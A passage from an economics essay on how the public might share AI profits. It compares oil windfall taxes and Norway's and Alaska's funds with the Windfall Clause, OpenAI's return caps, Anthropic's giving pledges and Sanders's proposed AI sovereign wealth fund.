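However, legislators set the dividend each year, and they also need money for the budget. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates that the formula in state law would have paid about $3,900. Keithley campaigns against cuts to the dividend, and quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called them "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A cut of $2,700 takes a much larger share of a cleaner's income than of a millionaire's.

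Legislators have also neglected the fund's future. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for the second year running, none of the earnings went into the part of the fund that the state cannot spend. Inflation therefore reduces that part's value. Norway's spending rule is not binding either, but its governments have largely followed it.

### Taxes on windfall profits

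In 1980 the United States was ending controls that had kept domestic oil cheap, and President Jimmy Carter wanted to tax the money this would bring oil companies. According to Tax Notes (2005), he suggested spending the revenue on public transport, alternative energy and help for poor families with their oil bills.

The windfall profit tax that Congress passed took a share of the difference between each barrel's market price and a base price, not a share of profits. The world price averaged $32.37 in 1980. For a barrel from a large company's old well, the base price was $12.81, so the tax was 70% of the remaining $19.56, or $13.69. Congress set a lower rate for newly discovered oil, eventually 22.5%. This fits Kades's distinction well, since companies had already found the old oil.

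Forecasters expected the 1980s windfall profit tax on crude oil to raise $393 billion, but it raised only $80 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Because companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, the government's net gain was about $38 billion. Revenue dried up when the oil price fell below the base price, which left nothing to tax. FRED's *Taxes on production and imports* shows annual revenue falling from $24.3 billion in 1981 to $0.4 billion in 1986.

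The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American oil production by between 1.2% and 8%, which made the country more dependent on imports. Congress repealed it in 1988, partly because it raised almost nothing but still required paperwork from companies and officials.

In 1997, Britain's new Labour government imposed a windfall tax on formerly state-owned utilities, such as water and electricity companies, which many people thought earlier governments had sold too cheaply. The government multiplied each company's average yearly profit in its first four years after the sale by nine, subtracted the sale price and took 23% of the difference. A company sold for £1 billion that then made £200 million a year would owe 23% of £800 million, or £184 million.

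This tax raised about £5.2 billion, mostly for a programme to help unemployed people find work. The companies could not avoid it by producing less, because they had already earned the profits. But many who bought the cheap shares had since sold them, so the tax fell partly on later shareholders who had paid the full price.

In 2022, the EU imposed a levy on fossil fuel companies of at least 33% of the profits it counted as a windfall. The European Commission expected the levy to raise about €25 billion to help households and businesses with their energy bills. ExxonMobil sued, arguing that the EU had no power to impose it.

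### A bacterium from Yellowstone

In 1966 the biologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone. They put a sample in a public collection. Two decades later, scientists at the company Cetus used one of its enzymes to improve PCR, a method of copying DNA, because the enzyme survives the high temperatures that PCR needs. Laboratories now use PCR in criminal investigations and Covid tests, among other things.

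Cetus paid Kary Mullis, the employee who thought of PCR, a $10,000 bonus. In 1991 it sold the rights to the drug company Roche for $300 million, and Roche later earned an estimated $2 billion in royalties. Yellowstone and Brock received nothing, though Brock said he was not complaining, because the bacterium had done so much good.

Brock had not been looking for a profitable product, so a payment to Yellowstone would not have changed his research. It might have changed what Cetus did, since the company had to spend money to turn the enzyme into a product. A small royalty on successful products would probably not have deterred Cetus, but a large fee for every sample might have, because most samples turn out to be worthless.

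In 1997 Yellowstone made a benefit-sharing deal with the biotechnology company Diversa, which agreed to pay $100,000 over five years and a royalty on any products. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that took effect in 2014, applies a similar idea between countries. A company that wants to study another country's plants or microbes may need that country's permission and must agree to share the benefits. The United States has not joined the protocol.

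The protocol has brought in less money than many poorer countries hoped. Some biologists complain that its permits delay basic research that will never make a profit. Companies can download a genetic sequence from a public database instead of collecting the organism. In 2024, governments agreed that large companies that profit from such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into a common fund, but the payments are voluntary.

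### At what rate does the search stop?

Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion trying to build a new kind of AI system. One of them, at random, earns $200 billion, and the rest earn nothing. Each company earns $20 billion on average, so investing is worthwhile.

Now suppose the government takes a share t of the winner's $200 billion and does nothing for the losers. Each company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is:

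20(1 − t) − 10

Expected profit falls to zero when the tax rate t is 50%. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average result, will not invest at any higher rate. Such a tax would fall only on a company that had made a fortune, but it would still stop the search, because the winner's fortune has to make up for nine likely failures.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this objection to windfall taxes on oil. In remarks published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, he compared them with the tax on gambling, where the government takes a share of your winnings but "if you lose, you lose alone".

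The government could instead share the losses. It would let the winner deduct its $10 billion of costs and refund each loser the same share t of what it had spent. The winner would then keep 190(1 − t), and each loser would be down by 10(1 − t). With a one in ten chance of winning, the expected profit is:

0.1 × 190(1 − t) − 0.9 × 10(1 − t) = 10(1 − t)

This is positive at any rate below 100%.

| Tax rate | Expected profit without refunds | Expected profit with refunds |
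|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 50% | Nothing | $5 billion |
| 78%, as in Norway | −$5.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

If it offers refunds, the government also does not need to know the odds. If each company's chance were really one in fifteen, the highest rate it would accept without refunds would fall from 50% to 25%. With refunds, the project would still be worth doing at any rate below 100%.

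### Caution and broken promises

Most investors are risk-averse. Suppose a company will accept a 90% chance of losing $10 billion only if it expects to make at least $4 billion on average. Without refunds, it stops investing once the tax passes 30%.

If the tax refunds losses in full, a cautious company may invest more because of it. Domar and Musgrave (1944) showed in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* that a tax which shares losses as well as gains makes an investment less risky. At a rate of 50%, the company in effect stakes $5 billion for a one in ten chance of $100 billion, which is the original gamble at half the size. A company that was happy with the original might therefore double its investment. Hlouskova and Tsigaris (2021) call this one of the most robust findings in the theory of public finance.

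It may be less reliable for AI. A company that spends twice as much on a training run may not earn twice as much from it, and it has to raise the money before any refund arrives.

Companies also have to believe that they will get the refund. At a rate of 78%, each company in the example would invest only if it thought it had at least a 69% chance of being paid. Companies would have reason to doubt that they would be paid, because the government would owe the nine losers about $70 billion, and voters may not want to give that much to failed AI companies. Some companies might also pass off other spending as losses.

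Under ordinary tax law, a company that loses money usually gets no refund but can deduct the loss from later profits. A start-up that closes gets nothing from this deduction, while Google can deduct its AI losses from its advertising profits. A high tax without refunds would therefore favour companies that are already rich.

Norway has paid such refunds since 2005. It first repaid 78% of exploration costs to oil companies that had no profits to tax, and in 2022 it replaced this with a broader refund for losses. Companies drilled about a dozen exploration wells in 2005 and 65 in 2009. Higher oil prices probably explain part of the increase, but the refunds made it much easier for small companies to explore. One newcomer, Lundin, made a discovery in 2010 that turned out to be part of Johan Sverdrup, one of Norway's largest oil fields.

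### A race with too many runners

Discouraging some companies does not always prevent a discovery. In the example, exactly one company wins. If one would still win with fewer companies competing, each remaining company would have a better chance. A 75% tax without refunds would then leave five companies in the race, each with a one in five chance of keeping $50 billion. One of them would still build the system, and the world would save the $50 billion the other five would have spent.

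If each company were instead trying its own approach, with a separate one-in-ten chance of success, every company that dropped out would make it less likely that anyone succeeded.

The race to build more capable AI models is probably closer to the first case, so a tax that drove one company out might do the public little harm beyond a short delay. But with fewer rivals, the winner could charge higher prices for longer. Searches for unusual drugs or new approaches to AI are closer to the second case.

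### Why one surprise leads to another

A surprise tax on past profits seems to avoid discouraging investment, because nobody can go back and invest less. That was one attraction of Britain's 1997 tax. If investors were certain that the tax would never be repeated, the government could take the money without discouraging anyone.

But investors learn from what governments do. Suppose the law contains no windfall tax, but the ten companies think there is a 60% chance that the government will take 90% of the winner's earnings. On average, they expect to lose 54% of those earnings, which is enough to stop a risk-neutral company from investing. The government then discourages the search without collecting anything. Promising never to take another windfall may not help much, since the government will be tempted again when someone makes the next fortune.

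Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem (2019), in *Finders, keepers?*, show how this can produce a cycle. When companies have found a lot of oil, the government taxes it heavily. The companies then explore less and find less, so the government cuts the tax to attract them back. Exploration recovers, and once profits are large again, the government raises the tax. In their model this can happen even if the government cares about the future, because it cannot bind itself to keep taxes low.

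Recent events in Europe give investors good reason to expect more windfall taxes. Euronews' *Six EU countries push for windfall tax on oil companies* (2026) reports that Germany, Italy and four other countries asked for a new levy in August 2026, after war in the Middle East had raised profits. In October the EU's tax commissioner said that the EU was considering one, according to Mediapool's *ЕС обмисля данък върху свръхпечалбите на петролните и газовите компании* (2026). EU tax laws normally need every country's agreement, but Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) describes a legal study that suggests the EU could avoid this requirement by basing the levy on energy or climate policy.

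Britain introduced another windfall tax in 2022, this time on oil and gas producers. It began at 25% and was due to end in 2025, but the government later raised it to 38% and extended it to 2030.

An expected tax is different because companies can take it into account before they invest, though it still discourages some projects if it is badly designed. Norway has kept its combined rate at 78% since 1992, so a company that drills there can be fairly confident about what it will keep. This is an argument for setting an AI tax before anyone knows which company will win. It is already a little late for that, because companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars under the present rules and a new tax would partly surprise them.

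### How much is AI like oil?

People who want the public to share in AI's profits often point to the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. The comparison is useful, but AI differs from oil in at least three ways that affect how much a government could collect.

One difference between AI and oil is that people have to build AI, whereas oil was there before anyone looked for it. Norway could treat its oil as public property from the start and let companies bid for the right to extract it. If a very high tax had kept them away, the oil would have stayed under the sea for a later government to sell. If a tax like that kept companies from building an AI system, the system would not exist, although in a close race a company in another country may build it instead.

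AI is also easier to move than an oil field. An oil company that dislikes Norway's tax cannot move its field to another country. An AI company can copy a model abroad in hours, and it can often arrange for a foreign subsidiary to own the rights and receive the profits. Data centres are harder to move because they need land, a power supply and thousands of tonnes of equipment, but a company can build its next one in a different country.

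AI companies also have to keep spending. After drilling a productive well, an oil company can often pump oil cheaply for years. A leading AI model may have rivals within months, so its owner has to pay for the next one almost immediately. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) points out that technology companies therefore reinvest most of their profits and pay small dividends. A fund that owned shares in them might become very valuable but have little cash to give people unless it sold the shares.

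The same problem affects a tax on profits. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax at Norway's rate would have raised nothing, and with full refunds the government would have owed the company about $440 million. A government that copied Norway would have to be willing to pay AI companies for some years before it received anything, and it would lose money if the boom ended badly.

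The comparison with oil could become closer over time. If Growiec and colleagues are right that most income will eventually go to physical capital, much of the rent from AI may come from chips, power and land rather than from models. Unlike chips, a site with plenty of cheap electricity cannot be moved to another country. A country could set the terms for using such sites before anyone builds, much as Norway does for its oil fields, and keep charging for them even if the companies and their models moved elsewhere.

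## Can AI companies bind themselves in advance to share?

Norway sets its terms before oil companies drill. AI companies could similarly commit to giving away part of any enormous profit before they know who will earn it. O'Keefe and colleagues detailed how this could work in their 2020 report on the Windfall Clause. The clause would turn an aim like Bostrom's common good principle into a contract without any government having to pass a law.

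### How the Windfall Clause works

A company that signs agrees to give away a rising share of its yearly pre-tax profit once that profit passes a set fraction of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit against world output because a profit that would be astonishing today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

They suggest four brackets as an illustration. The table applies them to a firm that earns 2% of world output, which is $2.4 trillion a year if the world produces $120 trillion.

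| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Amount in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | Nothing |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The firm would give away about 10.5% of its profit. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company never ends up with less by earning more. The 1% bracket is there partly so that the people who distribute the money can learn how while the sums are small. A company that has made small payments for years will also find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

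Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit, because that revenue is less than $70 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. To reach the 20% bracket, it would need a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion, almost 18 times its present revenue.

NVIDIA is closer, earning about $261 billion a year after tax at its latest quarterly rate, or 0.2% of world output. It would owe at least $1.4 billion if it had signed. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil producer Saudi Aramco was above the 0.1% line. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

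### Why signing early is cheap

Promising to share costs a company little if it is unlikely ever to have to keep the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, the clause would oblige it to give away about $488 billion a year. They put the cost of that promise in today's money at about $650 million, because the payments are distant and unlikely. Their formula takes 10% off for each year of delay, while the more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $447 million in cash that year.

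In return, the company might get some immediate benefits, such as customer goodwill and an advantage in hiring researchers who want to work somewhere responsible. Governments might also be less inclined to seize its profits or tax them heavily.

The cost of signing rises quickly as huge profits get closer. A company with an even chance of earning the same $5 trillion a year within five years would give up well over $1 trillion by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore thought that companies might never sign if they didn't do so soon. No leading AI company is known to have signed.

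Directors might also worry that shareholders could sue. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company may give to charity, but its directors must act in the company's interest. Courts rarely second-guess decisions to give, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a company's gift. Delaware courts do expect gifts to be reasonable, and they use the tax-deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. The illustrative brackets could require more than that. A firm whose profit equaled 10% of world output would have to give away 18% of its profit.

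O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though that sum would be absurd pay for running a small start-up.

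This defence suits a company that signs while success is unlikely, and it weakens as the company's prospects improve. Anthropic's directors have another defence because the company is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, which probably gives them more room to share profits.

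### When rivals gain by signing

A promise to share could also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier model of companies racing to build transformative AI.

The model dates from 2016 and comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Each company in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

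Suppose Alder is ahead of Birch by 0.2 in capability. Winning safely is worth 1 to either company, and a safe win by its rival is worth 0.5. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.4, Birch can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of winning safely. If Birch lets Alder win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so Birch has no reason to overtake. If Alder were any more careful, Birch would overtake. Alder therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

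In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by what Bova and colleagues call enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity (e) measures how much a company minds losing to a rival, and here it is 0.5. If the winner has to give away a share τ of the prize, losing matters less, and enmity falls to:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Here d measures how much a company minds the money going to good causes instead of to itself. The table assumes d is 0.2, so a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to either company.

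| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to Alder | Expected value to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both companies gain from every pledge in the table. Alder does best by pledging about 65%, the smallest share that removes the danger completely.

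Companies may also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. In a typical two-company race, Bova and colleagues find that both benefit from pledging the entire prize if a donated dollar is worth at least about 60 cents to them. More rivals make the race more dangerous, so companies have more to gain from signing and would do so even if they valued donations less. But a leader far enough ahead to be perfectly safe without the pledge only loses by signing.

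These results depend on the strong assumptions that disaster would hurt every company equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company that thinks its technology is safe would see little benefit in the clause. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up money while a rival keeps everything. One refusal, perhaps from a company in another country, could then keep the agreement from taking effect.

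They call the clause highly credible because companies rarely want to leave it during the race. But the temptation to break the promise is greatest after the race. Once Alder has won safely with a 65% pledge, it gets 0.87 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it breaks it. They assume in their model that the winner pays.

### Getting out of the promise

If a company refused to pay, the body meant to distribute the money could sue, because it would be the other party to the contract. But a company earning more than 1% of world output could afford to fight for years, and might be powerful enough to disrupt the proceedings.

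A company can also keep to a contract while making it useless. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. According to Fortune (2026), Unilever later fired the brand's chief executive after a fight over political issues. It also spun off its ice cream businesses, so the board could no longer cause problems for Unilever.

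A signatory might try to avoid the clause by moving its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. A company that instead paid its profits to shareholders before meeting its obligations would break the law on dividends, at least if the clause were legally binding.

Selling the AI system to a company that had not signed would not help shareholders much either, because the sale price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it too. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the company sold the system for $1.5 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $500 billion.

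These replies are fairly convincing for profits that a company reports. They do not help if it reports little profit, and taxes on profits have the same weakness. Anthropic, for example, reached a value of about $1.5 trillion while making an operating loss. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that tying payments to a company's market value might work better, since managers cannot easily push that value down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. It could avoid this by giving shares instead of cash.

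### Who chooses where the money goes

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money, but they want it to do as much good as possible and everyone to have some say in how it is spent. Their suggestions include electing some of the people in charge and letting individuals challenge decisions in court. They also consider giving the companies some influence, to make signing more attractive.

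This last suggestion is tempting because, in the racing model, companies sign more readily when they like the causes a clause would fund. The easiest clause to agree on would therefore pay for whatever the companies already wanted. A clause that paid the farmer in Malawi in cash might do more for people with a strong claim, but it would probably attract fewer signatures.

A deeper objection is that companies should not be deciding this at all. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare there. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say in the offer or the refusal.

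*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way of spreading profits and notes a concern that taxes alone may not be enough if a few companies make monopoly profits. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a voluntary clause, unlike most taxes, could send money abroad. They also support public solutions and see the clause as only one measure among many.

However, part of their case to companies is that signing could protect against heavy taxes. If it did, the public would lose some tax revenue and the right to decide how to spend that money. The clause is much easier to defend as an addition to taxes than as a replacement for them.

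### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it was a nonprofit that needed investors. It set up a company in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares. Sam Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors. Investors had also pressed for a change. SoftBank, for example, could cut its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

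OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. It holds 26% of the shares and Microsoft holds 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

Whether the restructuring hurt the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion, and ignore everyone else's shares. If OpenAI eventually produced $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but gets $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap but gets $1.3 trillion from the stake. So the restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if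 OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. The nonprofit also has rights to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could make up part of the difference.

The foundation's shares and rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its holdings, though this comparison is a little unfair because it had held the new shares for only two months. It has said it will spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but a charity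 can hold its wealth for a long time before anyone benefits from it.

OpenAI made its promise early, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend, but dropped it before the largest gains arrived. It could do so without breaking a contract because the people who could have insisted on the cap agreed to change it, when the company needed far more capital than in 2019. The people who might have benefited from the cap had no vote, although the attorneys general could represent the public's interest in the charity.

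A company can keep an early promise to share. Google said before its 2004 listing that it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits, and it followed through the next year. A much larger promise, due further in the future, probably needs someone outside the company who can block changes to it. Handing over shares early would also be safer than promising money later, because the recipient would already own them.

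### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, so the pledges are together worth about $112 billion at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in November 2026.

 Their stakes are nearly identical, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, points out.

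Anthropic's share filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders could meet them by giving to their own foundations. They also would not have to give up power, since together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that a founder who holds just 2% of their original shares keeps a say in how to use that special share.

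*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company promised $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and for testing policies that might help. That is slightly more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it goes more toward studying how to share the gains than toward sharing them.

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a much larger commitment, a fund with 5% of the company's shares. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. This resembles the version of the Windfall Clause based on market value, except that the board can decide not to add anything.

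The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is in no position to sue Anthropic over a broken promise. The way Anthropic chooses its board offers some protection, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the directors. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

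Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that all these schemes together will dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The founders' revocable pledges account for about 8 percentage points of that, more than the fund does. Other shareholders bear part of the cost, because the shares that Anthropic gives away reduce their portion of the company. OpenAI has reportedly considered offering the US government a 5% stake, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

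Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 changed what these promises are worth but not how binding they are. Four days later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the founders' pledges were still not legally binding and that the $200 million commitment still stood. The fund's shares were worth about $74 billion at that day's price. The next 2% could follow at about $124.50 a share, if the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported. Anthropic had not said when the fund would start paying out.

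The listing will also eventually let people sell their shares and give away the proceeds. Many employees have to wait until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders can sell some shares around then but may have to hold the rest until November 2027. Until then, they can change their minds about the 80% without breaking any agreement.

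## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away their shares, but they can still change their minds. Some politicians would rather not depend on such promises and want the government to own shares in AI companies on the public's behalf.

Owning shares is different from taxing profits, especially when a company grows for years without making a profit. Suppose Alder is worth $1 trillion, and the government can either tax its profits at 20% or own 20% of its shares.

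| What happens to Alder in a year | 20% tax on profits | 20% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Its value doubles, but it makes no profit | Nothing | The shares gain $200 billion |
| It makes $50 billion, pays it all to shareholders and keeps its value | $10 billion | $10 billion in dividends |
| It makes a loss, and its value halves | Nothing | The shares lose $100 billion |

Owning shares lets the public benefit from gains that a profits tax would miss, such as the rise in Anthropic's value while it was making an operating loss. But the public cannot spend those gains until the company pays dividends or the government sells some shares, and by then the price may have fallen. Shares also usually give the government votes in the company, which a tax does not.

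### Spreading ownership

Predistribution means spreading ownership or opportunity before income arises, rather than taxing and transferring income afterwards. Free schooling is an example, because it raises what people can earn. Schooling would help much less if AI could do almost every job, since nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

Universal basic capital is a form of predistribution suited to that situation. Everyone gets a share in productive assets, and the share pays a return. The difficulty is keeping ownership spread out. Suppose every American had $20,000 of AI shares that paid $1,000 a year. Someone behind on the rent might sell theirs for $15,000, and the buyer would probably already have plenty of shares. Something like this happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers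 for very little, and a small group soon owned much of the country's industry.

The holdings would therefore have to be non-transferable. People could not sell them or borrow against them, because a lender could take the shares of anyone who failed to repay.

Congress tried this on a smaller scale in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving them shares in new corporations. The recipients could not sell their shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. This kept ownership among Alaska Natives and their heirs, but children born after 1971 did not automatically get shares. A national scheme could avoid leaving out later generations by taking back each person's shares at death and giving them to a newborn.

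A public wealth fund is simpler, because the state owns the shares and pays out the returns. Nobody can sell their part, but legislators can cut the payments, as they have in Alaska.

### Half of every AI company

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026 as S. 4825, would create such a fund. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other equipment for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That is a much broader group than the largest AI companies, which Sanders's office presents as the plan's target. A firm that sells self-driving tractors might qualify, because the bill counts any machine that uses AI to do commercial or industrial work partly on its own.

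Each company would have to issue new shares to the fund until the fund owned half of the company. If Alder had a billion shares worth $1,000 each, it would create another billion for the fund. Alder would still be worth $1 trillion, so the share price would fall to $500. The company would keep its cash and chips, but its existing shareholders would lose half the value of their holdings.

The fund would receive half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that the founders of some technology companies own. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

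AI companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate the AI business from the rest. Google, for example, would have to split its AI from its advertising, even though advertising profits have helped pay for the AI. A company in another line of business could not hold shares in a separated AI company. Read literally, this rule would stop Microsoft's software business from keeping its 27% stake in OpenAI.

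A commission of seven people would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. Those representatives would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even where this reduced profits.

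With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need some support from other shareholders to pass one. The bill would require it to publish its votes and forbid it to coordinate competing companies. That ban may be hard to enforce, because the commission would vote half of the shares in all of them.

### Would everyone get $1,000?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,026 each for about 341 million people.

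But the bill does not guarantee anyone a cheque. It lets Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs, and Congress could spend the money on health care or housing instead.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Large technology companies usually pay out far less than 5% of their value. If dividends averaged 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

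To provide the full $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the other shareholders would get half. That is more than the AI-related investment projected for the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service reports as nearly $600 billion. The commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. Alternatively, Congress could borrow money for the cheques and wait for the shares to grow in value, but if the shares fell, taxpayers would be left with the debt.

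The $7 trillion is also uncertain. It implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion in total, and some of them, such as Google's, have no share price of their own. Investors might also pay less for shares in companies that a commission could steer away from profit. If prices fell by 30% when the bill passed, the payment would drop to about $720, even if the fund had the cash.

### Who would bear the losses?

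Sanders's office also claims that if the companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in the narrow sense that the government, having paid nothing for the shares, would have no investment to lose and, as a shareholder, would not normally be liable for the companies' debts.

But the fund would own half of the companies' stock, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. If share prices halved, it would lose $3.5 trillion, and a 5% payout would drop from about $1,000 a person to about $500. People who had come to rely on the money might lose half of it just as a recession threatened their jobs.

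Norway's fund is less exposed, because it owns shares in thousands of companies across many industries and the government spends only about 3% of it a year. Sanders's fund would start with a single industry.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure these companies never fail. If it rescued them, taxpayers would bear losses too. The bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still use other money, and voters with a stake in the companies might want it to.

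### Smaller stakes

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund was one of the *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* that OpenAI published in April 2026 and described as early and exploratory. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in both AI companies and the many other firms that adopt AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the initial money would come from.

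Besides being safer, a fund that spreads its investments is more likely to share in the gains from AI. If competition drives down the profits of the companies that make the models, most of the gains may go to firms that use AI or own the hardware. A fund that owned only the model makers would then miss those gains.

President Trump also said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called a partnership with the public "a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a plan for all the leading American AI companies to put 5% of their shares into one fund modelled on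 Alaska's. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's April proposal | The July talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 50% | Not specified | 5% |
| What the fund would own | AI companies | AI companies and firms that use AI | Leading American AI companies |
| Who would get the returns | The public, through cheques or services | Citizens, directly | Citizens, through yearly dividends |

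The bill names OpenAI and Anthropic among the industry leaders that support an AI wealth fund, but supporting a fund is different from agreeing to give up half of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of its shares would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 5% annual payout would give each person about $6 a year. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave up 5%, the payout would be about $100 a person each year.

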